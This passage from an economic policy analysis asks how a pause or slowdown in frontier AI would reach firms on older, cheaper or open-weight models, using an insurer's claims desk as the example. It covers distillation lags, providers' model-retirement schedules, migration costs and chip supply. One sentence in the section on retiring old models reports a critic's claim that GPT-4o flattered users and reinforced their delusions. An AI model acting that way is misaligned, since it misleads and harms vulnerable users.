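One piece of its evidence is out of date. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. In a later trial, which METR (2026) reported in February, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for programmers who had also been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. In a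 survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR is cautious about that figure because people in its first trial had greatly overestimated their gains.

The National attributes the original 19% slowdown mainly to organisational problems. If those problems were the whole explanation, the later improvement should have come from better working habits. But the models and tools also improved between the trials, and METR's results don't show how much each change contributed. Some of the improvement may have come from advances that a slowdown in frontier AI would delay.

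A stronger argument is that firms have more reason to invest in their AI systems when models change less often. *AI's Big Leaps Are Slowing. That Could Be a Good Thing*, an August 2025 Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, suggested that firms would invest more confidently if AI were "less of a moving target". The article was wrong that progress was stalling, but its point about incentives still makes sense. Suppose the insurer can spend $60,000 on a better harness that saves $10,000 a month. If it expects a new model to make the harness unnecessary after four months, it will recover only $40,000, so it should wait. If the next model is a year away, the harness saves $120,000 and is well worth building. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* supports this reasoning. It found large gains from improving harnesses, but each model needed different changes, so a firm that switched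 models would have to repeat the search.

This helps firms that keep up with new releases more than it helps the insurer. A claims desk that runs a fixed version of an old model already works with a model that doesn't change. If it hasn't improved its harness in two years, the pace of releases probably isn't the reason.

Time alone may not remove the obstacles to adoption. For example, an insurer whose legal department won't let a model read customers' files will have the same problem after a pause in frontier AI. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the main constraint on firms was their own readiness. By the following June, the gap between its heaviest and typical customers had widened, although the typical firms had access to the same models throughout. Michael Chui of McKinsey told the Wall Street Journal that corporate adoption would take decades because so much besides the software has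 to change. If he is right, a pause of six months or a year would make little difference to most firms, and some managers might treat it as permission to put the work off.

Some work would have to wait for a better model, however well the firm organised itself. The insurer can roughly identify this work by running its model 20 times on each of 50 difficult injury claims. If the model sometimes succeeds on a claim, a better harness will probably make it succeed more often. If it fails all 20 times, the staff should first check whether it had the right documents and tools. If it did, more time with the same model is unlikely to help.

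## How frontier advances reach cheaper and open models

If the insurer's old model fails all 20 attempts at an injury claim, the firm probably needs a better model, and it will probably buy a cheap one. A frontier model may already have the ability the insurer needs, but other developers still have to reproduce it in a smaller, cheaper or downloadable model, which the insurer then has to test and install. Because of these steps, a slowdown at the frontier affects the insurer only after a delay.

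### From a frontier laboratory to the claims desk

Suppose a new frontier model can read the medical reports and witness statements in a disputed injury claim and work out who was probably at fault. Once the model is on sale, other developers know this is possible and can try to reproduce it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives two examples. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less training compute.

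Some methods spread because their inventors publish them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published experiments on "attention residuals", a change in how a network passes information between its layers. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, one version matched the standard design with 20% less training compute. Frontier laboratories can read such papers too, so publication does not necessarily narrow their lead. When a laboratory keeps its methods secret, rivals piece them together from partial descriptions, gossip and people they hire. Even a rival that knew the full method on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own model.

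Distillation is quicker than working out a method from scratch. The developer writes a large number of invented injury claims, sends them to the frontier model and stores its reasoning and conclusions. It throws out answers that fail a check, then trains a smaller model to predict the remaining text, one token at a time. The developer can also use the frontier model to write new practice claims or mark the smaller model's attempts. Text that a model writes for training is called synthetic data.

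Distillation doesn't take much text. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, takes around 4 billion tokens. At the $50 per million output tokens that OpenAI charges for Astra, that much text from a teacher model would cost $200,000. Epoch also roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad abilities with several times less compute. The saving can be much larger for one narrow skill.

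Small models trained by distillation learn some things much better than others. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of an older open-weight model, Qwen2.5. In the table, active parameters are those a model uses for any one token. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
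| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student loses less than 5 points on MATH but more than 22 on GPQA. A small model might therefore learn to check the arithmetic in a repair bill long before it could judge an injury claim that requires extensive medical knowledge. Distillation is also rarely enough for long tasks with many steps, so the developer usually has to add reinforcement learning.

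A frontier laboratory can distil its own model into a smaller one before releasing either. OpenAI released GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini on the same day in August 2025, and human voters preferred the larger model's answers only about 56% of the time. A customer who buys lower-tier models from a leading laboratory may therefore get a new ability sooner than one who waits for open-weight models.

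The last step is the firm's own upgrade cycle. Suppose an open model matches the frontier of six months earlier, and an insurer spends three months testing it before adopting it and upgrades once a year. The insurer is nine months behind the frontier right after an upgrade and 21 months behind just before the next one, for an average of 15. Most of that average comes from the insurer's own testing and upgrade schedule, which a slowdown in frontier AI wouldn't change.

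### How long the lag is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general estimate, using an Artificial Analysis index built for comparing models over time. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score to when its weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, or about three months. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

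Kimi's lag grew by 29 days over a 29-day period because no better open model had appeared. Any estimate of the lag on a single date depends on whether that date falls just before or just after a big open release.

Averaging the lag over many days avoids this problem. For every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This method favors open models, because it treats a model as caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scoring. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average rose to six months.

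Applying Raschka's method to Epoch's scores gives similar lags for closed lower-tier models. GPT-5 mini reached a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed 113 days earlier. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about six and a half months behind, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, in May 2026, was about three months behind. Each score is uncertain by several points, so these lags could easily be off by a couple of months.

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. On the main Artificial Analysis index, it fell from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*. But in *Prediction*, Dborin measured the lag separately on 18 benchmarks and found that the average had stayed at just under five months. Dborin's company, Doubleword, sells software for running models, so it would presumably have preferred the lag to be shrinking.

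The lag also differs between abilities. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for two slightly earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap can look very different on a single test. GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

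A firm that wants to run a model on its own modest hardware has to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one top gaming chip, which costs under $2,500, matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI used four measures of general ability and warned that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests.

The best open models have since become too big for most firms to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs at least eight very expensive chips to run. In a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that both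 gaps are larger than the four months in its headline. An insurer that downloads models to avoid depending on a supplier could easily be a year behind before it starts testing.

### Why the real lag may be longer

Developers can raise a model's score on a public test by training it on closely similar tasks. *How far behind are open models?* checked for this with 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Some of the difference may arise because some hosting companies run open models imperfectly, but a firm that buys access from one of those companies would have the same problem.

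People who use the models for work also notice a difference. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (August 2026) gave Kimi K3 a higher combined score than Claude Fable 5 on their chosen tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better products and largely to the limits of benchmarks. *On Kimi K3*, from an AI newsletter, says that all of K3's published scores came from its highest effort setting, which uses a lot of tokens. The newsletter's best guess was that K3 was six months behind, whereas Raschka's method gives 95 days.

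These lags also start on the day a closed model goes on sale, which may be long after its training ended. Cloutier and colleagues put the time between the two at 218 days for GPT-4 and, if training ended in mid-February, about 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos. A firm 12 months behind the models on sale could therefore be 16 to 19 months behind the training runs that produced them. If all frontier training stopped tomorrow, laboratories could keep releasing finished models for some months, and the firm would notice the halt that much later.

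The lag may also look shorter when measured by how long ago closed models reached an open model's current score than by how long open models will take to reach the best closed model's current score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes these two measures. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index and the best closed model scored 368. The frontier had passed 337 three months earlier, but open models might need six months to gain the remaining 31 points. The six-month figure is the relevant one for a firm waiting for an ability that only today's best model has.

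Benchmarks can exaggerate how far cheap models lag behind frontier models on easy work. If both correctly summarise an insurance claim for a dented bumper, the insurer loses nothing on that task by using a model that is a year behind.

### A model with a fixed lag

A simple formula shows when a slowdown would reach the insurer. Let F(t) be the capability of the best model on sale at time t, and let L be the firm's total lag. The firm's own capability is then

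A(t) = F(t − L)

The formula approximates the firm's upgrades as continuous, so it doesn't apply to a firm that never changes models. That firm's A(t) stays constant whatever happens at the frontier.

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on its capabilities index since September 2024. If we set the frontier at 0 when the slowdown begins, the insurer's 12-month lag (L) puts it at −14.

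Suppose the frontier halts for 6 months and then resumes its old pace. The insurer notices nothing for the first 12 months, because it is still receiving improvements made before the halt. It reaches 0 in month 12 and stays there until month 18, when the first improvements made after the halt arrive. From then on it remains 7 points below where it would have been without the halt, slightly less than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

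Suppose the frontier moves at half speed, 7 points a year, for 24 months. The insurer again notices nothing for the first year. The models it uses then improve at half speed from month 12 until month 36, a year after the frontier has returned to normal speed.

| Months after the slowdown begins | Firm with no slowdown | Firm after a 6-month halt | Firm after 24 months at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
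| 0 | −14 | −14 | −14 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 36 | 28 | 21 | 14 |
| 48 | 42 | 35 | 28 |

The halt is worse for the insurer in month 18, the two slowdowns are equally bad in month 24, and half speed is worse after that. Two years at half speed set progress back by a year, twice as much as the halt does. In both cases, a longer lag delays the loss but does not reduce it.

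Real firms upgrade in steps, which makes the plateau harder to see. If the insurer changes models once a year, each upgrade normally adds 14 points. A 6-month halt might reduce one upgrade's gain to 7 points, or spread the loss across two upgrades. The staff could easily blame a disappointing upgrade on the supplier they chose.

### What followers could do during a slowdown

The fixed lag already assumes some catching up by open models. Suppose the insurer's 12-month lag consists of 6 months for an open model to match the frontier and 6 more for testing and upgrading. Open models are 7 points behind when the halt begins. They keep improving at the usual rate and are level with the frontier when the halt ends in month 6. The result for the insurer depends on how open models progress after that.

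If they fall back to their usual six-month lag when the frontier starts moving, the insurer gets the plateau in the table. If they stay level with the frontier, they keep improving without a break, so the insurer has no plateau.

Followers would have more time to catch up under the half-speed slowdown. If they kept gaining their usual 14 points a year while the frontier gained 7, they would catch up after 12 months. The insurer would then notice the slowdown in month 18 instead of month 12. If the followers then kept pace with the frontier, the insurer would be at 21 points in month 36, compared with 14 under the fixed lag and 28 with no slowdown. The followers could also overtake the frontier, in which case the slowdown might never reach the insurer.

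Some evidence suggests that followers can catch up when the frontier barely moves. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, whereas the typical leader since then has lasted about seven weeks. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI built GPT-4's immediate successors mainly to be cheaper and faster. On their combined score, open models had almost matched the last of these successors, GPT-4o, by December 2024, with 94.1 against 95.5. But OpenAI had already released an early version of o1 that September, which opened a new gap. OpenAI had been developing reasoning models all along, so frontier research had not halted.

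Open models are also catching up faster. It took them about 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the current generation of agents. They find that the catch-up time has roughly halved with each generation.

Another estimate comes from the falling cost of matching an existing model. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* looks at how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls after some model has first reached it. The typical fall is 16-fold a year by the median and about 58-fold by the mean. If the compute falls by a factor of k each year, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute can match a stationary target after

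1 ÷ log₁₀(k) years

That comes to about 10 months at the median rate and 7 at the mean. The real time could be longer, because the estimate leaves out many closed models whose training compute is undisclosed. Some of the saving comes from distilling stronger models, so it doesn't show what followers could do without them.

### Whether lower tiers would keep improving

During a halt in training, developers could still use today's best models as teachers. A small model that is 20 points behind Claude Fable could improve a lot with Fable as its teacher before it needed a better one. The smallest models would therefore probably keep improving for longest, although the R1 results suggest that they would level off well below their teacher's performance.

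Developers can also improve a model they have already pre-trained. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training. OpenAI's experience suggests that such gains can continue for years. The company recently published how well its base models predict text, a measure of progress in pre-training alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of the improvement users saw over that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning.

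Cheaper and open models would probably keep improving during a 6-month halt in frontier development, at least if their developers could keep training. A law that also covered small models could stop much of this improvement, and a threshold of 10^25 operations would cover some of them. A voluntary slowdown by a few American companies would not have that effect. Axios reported in August that Chinese laboratories were pressing ahead while some American ones delayed releases over security risks.

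A reason to think cheaper and open models depend on the frontier is that the big ideas mostly come from there. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which have far more compute than most rivals, developed modern language models and reasoning models. It sees no good reason to expect laboratories with a tenth of the compute to find new methods faster, since testing ideas also takes compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. The post-training that greatly improved GPT-5.2 was also developed at the frontier, and followers then copied it.

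Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, argues that laboratories can use distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, for the expensive last step of turning a strong base model into a near-frontier one. On this view, each Western advance gives Chinese laboratories another model to distill, and a halt would leave them with no new ones. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens.

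Followers also improve their models by means other than copying. The policy writer Dean Ball thinks distillation is not enough to explain Kimi K3's performance, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. *On Kimi K3* agrees and gives more weight to the model's size, 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot also credits its own design changes with making training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for Kimi K2, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. Neither the larger size nor the design changes require a new frontier model. However, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes the model as the result of scaling up known methods, so it is weaker evidence that Moonshot could find the next major method.

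Followers would probably keep improving until they neared the level where the frontier stopped, then slow down. The main disagreement is over how much they would slow. For a firm whose models lag the frontier by 12 months, the answer makes little difference in the first year, because followers would still be learning from existing models whether or not they depend on the frontier.

A slowdown in which laboratories withhold new models could have an earlier effect, because outsiders could not train their own models on the new models' outputs. When Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, followers' progress did not obviously slow. On Epoch's index, the best open-weight score rose from 148.2 in late January to 151.6 in late April, a rate of about 15 points a year, which is close to the frontier's long-run pace. But both scores have wide margins of error, and OpenAI, Google and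 Anthropic released other strong models in those months. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if every leading laboratory withheld its best work at once.

### Evidence that would settle it

A halt in frontier development would show whether followers depend on it only after the best open models had caught up, since both sides expect benchmark scores to rise in the first months. If open models' scores on private tests then kept rising at roughly the earlier rate, followers could evidently make progress without new frontier models to learn from. If the scores flattened and rose again only after frontier development resumed, that would be strong evidence of dependence. Private tests matter because a developer with nothing new to copy could still raise its scores on public tests by practising for them.

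Researchers could test how much followers depend on current frontier models without waiting for a halt. They could train three copies of one base model with the same amount of compute, the first on answers from a current frontier model, the second on answers from a year-old one, and the third only on its own automatically graded attempts. If the first copy did much better than the others on tasks that none of the teachers had seen, the result would indicate that fresh outputs matter a great deal. A small difference would suggest that old teachers and reinforcement learning were enough. The experiment would somewhat understate followers' dependence, because it would not capture what they learn just from knowing that something is possible.

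Blocking distillation would be another test. If Anthropic and its rivals managed to cut some laboratories off from their models' outputs while others kept access, researchers could compare the two groups' progress over the next few releases. The laboratories would need similar amounts of compute, and those that lost access would have a strong incentive to hide any workarounds.

Some of the best evidence would come from developers' records of how much of their training text came from other companies' models, and how much worse their own models did in experiments without that text. An insurer choosing a supplier of cheap models could ask for those figures, but a supplier that had broken another company's terms of use would be unlikely to provide them.

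## Whether older models would stay available, and at what price

An insurer waiting for cheap models to catch up needs its old model to keep working in the meantime. If the old model is closed, its provider decides how long to offer it, and at present that is usually one to two and a half years from release. A slowdown at the frontier would probably lengthen that period somewhat. It could also make old models cheaper or more expensive to run, depending mostly on what happens to the chip supply.

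### How a provider retires a model

When a provider retires a model, it announces a retirement date and recommends a replacement. Before that date, it may close the model to new customers and stop existing ones from fine-tuning it. It then switches the model off, and software that still calls it gets an error. Some providers instead forward these requests to a newer model. An insurer's claims software, for example, would then keep running, but possibly on a model that nobody at the insurer has tested.

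The table compares the policies in OpenAI's documentation, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google's Gemini release notes, AWS's *Model lifecycle* and Microsoft's support pages. Amazon Bedrock (part of AWS) and Microsoft Foundry are cloud services that sell models from many developers.

| Service | Usual notice | When new customers lose access | After the retirement date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months | No general rule | Requests fail, unless OpenAI agrees to sell dedicated capacity |
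| Anthropic | At least 60 days | No general rule | Requests fail |
| Google (Gemini) | Varies | Varies | Requests often go to a newer model |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months, or 45 days for some newer models | When the notice period begins | Requests fail, unless the customer has a private deal |
| Microsoft Foundry | Fixed date from launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before | 12 months after launch | Automatic upgrade or failure, depending on the contract and settings |

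The minimum periods have exceptions. OpenAI promises only three months' notice for specialised versions of its models, may withdraw a preview model with two weeks' notice, and can give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Its schedule also gives customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027, without stating a reason, although these look like ordinary models that should get six.

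Google has given some of the shortest warnings. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, with an introductory price due to last until the end of the year. On October 8, eight weeks after the release, Google announced that requests for the model now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Even an explicit assurance that a model will stay available may not last long. On September 18 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, to preserve capacity, and said it would keep serving them until further notice. It gave that notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro on November 2, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. From December 1 Google forwarded requests for the model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, at that model's prices. The newer model doesn't accept some settings that worked with the old one, so a firm that relied on the forwarding might still have had to change its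 code.

On Microsoft's service, a customer with a standard contract can choose to upgrade when a new default model appears, to upgrade only when the old one retires, or never to upgrade, in which case the software stops working when the old model retires. Customers who reserve capacity have to migrate manually. An insurer that must approve each model before using it on claims might reasonably prefer an error message to an unapproved replacement, as long as someone monitors for the error.

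### Claude Sonnet 4.5 from release to shutdown

Suppose the claims desk uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on September 29, 2025. Its lifecycle dates depend on where the insurer buys it. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists Amazon's dates for models that became available on Bedrock before September 7, 2026.

| Date | Bought from Anthropic | Bought through Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
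| September 30, 2026 | Notice of retirement | |
| October 8, 2026 | | Notice begins, new customers lose access |
| November 30, 2026 | Shutdown | |
| January 8, 2027 | | Anthropic may raise the price |
| April 8, 2027 | | Shutdown |

The model lasted 14 months on Anthropic's own service and will last a little over 18 on Bedrock. The extra four months matter a lot to a firm that adopts models slowly. John O'Connell, the consultant quoted earlier, put the time from evaluating a model to using it in production at 12 to 24 months for a large enterprise. A firm that started evaluating this model on release day and took 12 months would have had two months of use on Anthropic's service. A firm that took 24 months would have had to switch models before it launched.

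There is a similar gap for GPT-5, which OpenAI will shut down on December 11, 2026, 16 months after release. Microsoft's June schedule kept it available until February 6, 2027. But an intermediary can also stop offering a model before its developer does. *Scheduled for Retirement*, from T-Systems, a German company that resells access to models, gave November 30, 2026 as the last day for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released the model only in June and had announced no retirement date.

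### What migration costs

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes a migration method that its developers tested in an enterprise, estimates that models are retired and replaced roughly every 12 months. Each retirement affects every product built on the model. The firm also has to rewrite its instructions before it can judge a replacement fairly, since a good model may do badly with instructions written for another. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of migration in open-source software, cites earlier research in which reusing instructions on a different model without adjusting them substantially reduced accuracy.

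It also cites evidence that average scores can hide new mistakes. Suppose the insurer tests both models on 1,000 past claims, and the old model gets 920 right and the new one gets 940. The new model could have fixed 50 of the old model's errors and made 30 new ones. If those 30 all involve the same kind of policy, the upgrade will leave the customers who hold it worse off.

Eddy (2026), in *As AI Models Age Out, Enterprises Pay the Price*, reports that Ashish Nadkarni, an analyst at the research firm IDC, thinks the day-to-day work of adjusting connected systems and procedures after a switch to a new model often costs more than the migration itself. Nadkarni recommends building software in separate parts so that a firm can replace the model without rewriting the rest. This is sensible for a new system but does little for an insurer that built its claims software two years ago.

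A firm that misses a change in its model's behavior can lose money without seeing any technical fault. Gartner's *AI Model Updates* (2026) advises companies to track their AI systems' decisions, for instance by comparing the prices offered to identical customers from week to week. It forecasts that revenue tied to unmonitored AI will grow from $150 billion to $1 trillion by 2028. Those figures measure revenue, not expected losses, and Gartner sells advice to the companies it is warning.

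Sometimes the replacement is better but the firm can't use it. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a family wellness app that had to process its data in Canada. The recommended replacements seemed to be available only with processing in the United States, in Europe or worldwide. An insurer that had promised customers to process their data in Canada might have to change suppliers for the same reason.

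Fine-tuning makes a firm more dependent on the original model. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned version on the same day as its base model, and the insurer would then have to train a replacement from scratch. It may be unable to, because OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new training after January 6, 2027. Microsoft will run fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 until October 2027, a year after it retires the ordinary version. The earlier worry that a slowdown law might stop an insurer from fine-tuning therefore matters less for OpenAI's direct customers, who are losing the option anyway.

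Suppose a migration costs the insurer $40,000, mostly for two engineers over six weeks and for adjusters who check the results. In the earlier example, processing a million claims with a cheap model cost about $8,400, so one forced migration costs nearly as much as processing five million claims. For a firm of this size, how long a model stays available can matter more than its price per token.

### Whether a slowdown would lengthen service lives

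Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new releases. If there were fewer new releases, it would need less of that capacity. Its customers would also have less reason to leave their current models, which would affect the cost of keeping an old model running.

To serve a model, a provider has to keep its weights loaded on a group of chips. Suppose the smallest workable group costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month. If customers send the model 20 billion tokens a month, the chips cost 88 cents per million tokens. If most customers move to a successor and only 1 billion tokens remain, the same chips cost $17.50 per million. A provider can reduce the waste by sharing chips between models, but an unpopular model still tends to cost more per customer. A slowdown would delay customers' move to a successor.

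Some evidence fits this explanation. Microsoft scheduled GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to retire about 18 months after launch, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 after only about 12. Microsoft sets these dates at launch, so they are a better guide than the lifespans of retired models, because any recent model that has already retired must have had a short life. The change came as OpenAI was releasing models every few months, but faster releases may not have caused it, since OpenAI or Microsoft may have changed its policy for another reason.

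Anthropic's small Haiku models show the same pattern. Claude Haiku 3 stayed in service for more than two years, although Anthropic normally announces a model's retirement about a year after release. It also outlasted its successor, Haiku 3.5. Anthropic has updated the Haiku line less often than its Sonnet line, where several recent models lasted 12 to 14 months. Haiku 3's unusually low price may explain some of its longevity, because it gave customers a reason to stay.

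Providers can also choose to postpone a model's retirement. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that in September 2026 Google postponed the retirement of one image model from October 2026 to March 2027. Microsoft sometimes keeps a preview model available until a suitable replacement exists, but it refuses extensions for ordinary models.

The benefit would go mainly to firms on recent models. If each model normally retires a certain time after its successor appears, a six-month halt could add up to six months to the life of today's flagship, which has no successor yet. The insurer's model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, already has three successors, so its provider could retire it on schedule and recommend one of those. A slowdown would help this insurer only through its effect on capacity, and perhaps at its next migration, since the replacement would last longer. If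 the replacement's life rose from 14 months to 20, the $40,000 migration would average $2,000 a month instead of about $2,900.

A provider could still have good reasons to retire an old model. A newer, smaller model may do the same work on fewer chips, and developers would probably keep making small models during most kinds of slowdown. Old models can also be less safe. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that GPT-4o's training had made it flatter users and reinforce their delusions, and that users' devotion to it was part of the problem. A provider can often correct such a fault with more training, but under a pause that banned modification, it would have to restrict the model or withdraw it.

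A government can also force a withdrawal, as the US government did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model early over security or compliance problems. The notice periods in the table would not protect the insurer in such cases.

### Open-weight models and the power to ban them

A cloud company can stop offering an open-weight model, so a firm that rents one is only partly protected. Amazon removed Meta's 405-billion-parameter model from Bedrock on July 7, 2026, about two years after Meta released it. According to AWS, several newer Meta models will follow on March 30, 2027, along with open models from Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and others. Customers can move to another host or download the same weights and run them, which isn't possible with a retired Claude model. A firm that already runs the model on its own machines doesn't have to do anything.

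A government can forbid firms to use an open-weight model they have already downloaded, or refuse to do business with firms that use it, even though nobody can recall the file. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), their report described American companies' growing use of these models as a security risk and included Airbnb and DoorDash among its examples. The chairs also called for stronger American open models.

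The recommendations would not directly affect most insurers. An insurer that covers federal employees under a government contract might have to give up a Chinese model, while a competitor without such a contract could keep it. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years. Firms in VentureBeat's survey typically needed several weeks for one system, but finding every Chinese model, including those inside purchased software, would be a much larger job, especially if vendors used distilled or renamed versions.

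China may itself restrict the supply. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using a model through a website, app or API. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

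Under Beijing's rules, the insurer could therefore keep a Chinese model it downloaded last year. Its next upgrade is less certain, because an official can delay or refuse even a simplified licence. Such a delay could affect firms that rely on cheap open models more than a slowdown among American laboratories would, since many of the best of those models are Chinese.

Critics can fairly object that American restrictions on the cheapest suppliers would send business to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, since open-weight models are far cheaper than closed ones on Vercel's gateway. Critics also feared that the slowdown itself would entrench the leaders. If the restrictions and the slowdown coincided, the leaders could hold back new models without worrying that a cheaper rival would catch up.

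The reply is that a rule can be justified even if some companies gain from it. A hidden weakness in a model that runs part of the power grid would be dangerous whatever Anthropic charged for the alternative. The chairs also support American open models, which would compete on price with the laboratories that sell closed models, and this partly answers the objection. By Raschka's measure, though, the best American open model still trails the best Chinese one. An exclusion confined to sensitive work would cost most firms little, but a general ban would probably raise prices, at least until American open models improved.

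### How fast capability has become cheaper

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen quickly. The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index estimated that matching GPT-3.5 on a broad test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024, a 286-fold fall, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. The fastest falls were measured over short periods, so they may not have lasted.

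Better chips, better serving software and competition between providers account for some of the decline, but much of it comes from small new models that can do what only a large one could do before. In Stanford's comparison, the 7-cent model was a small version of Google's Gemini 1.5, released in 2024. OpenAI had not cut the price of the original GPT-3.5 to 7 cents.

A firm that stays with one model therefore misses most of the fall in prices. Providers sometimes cut the price of an existing model, but the firm usually has to switch models to get the full saving. The insurer needs to know whether a slowdown would interrupt the supply of small models that match older ones.

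In the short run, a slowdown in frontier AI probably wouldn't affect firms that use only older models, because developers could keep distilling today's best models into smaller ones. Summarizing claims, for example, takes far less capability than frontier models have, and small models can take over such work without a new flagship. Prices would get worse for these firms sooner under a law that also covered small models.

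### Moving chips from training to serving

Training and serving use many of the same chips, so a halt in training could free a lot of them for customers. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing that year, $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving. Moving a fifth of the research and training capacity to serving would have increased the capacity available to customers by half.

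That split is two years old, and serving may well take a larger share now that far more people pay for AI. If a laboratory used 70% of its chips for serving and 30% for research, moving a fifth of the research chips to serving would add only about 9% to serving capacity. Customers benefit most at the laboratories that spend the most on research relative to sales.

How many chips become available also depends on the kind of slowdown. A long halt to large training runs would free many of them. Anthropic's 14-day rule might free none, because safety researchers can use the machines during the wait. If a laboratory finishes a model and withholds it, the computing time for training has already been used, but the chips that would have run the new model can keep running older ones.

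More capacity may not lower prices. A laboratory could let some of its chip rental contracts end, or buy fewer chips next year. It could also use the spare chips to run its models longer on each answer, giving customers better results at the same or a higher price. The insurer would be most likely to see a price cut if several laboratories had idle chips at once and had already committed to paying for them.

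### The data center moratorium bill

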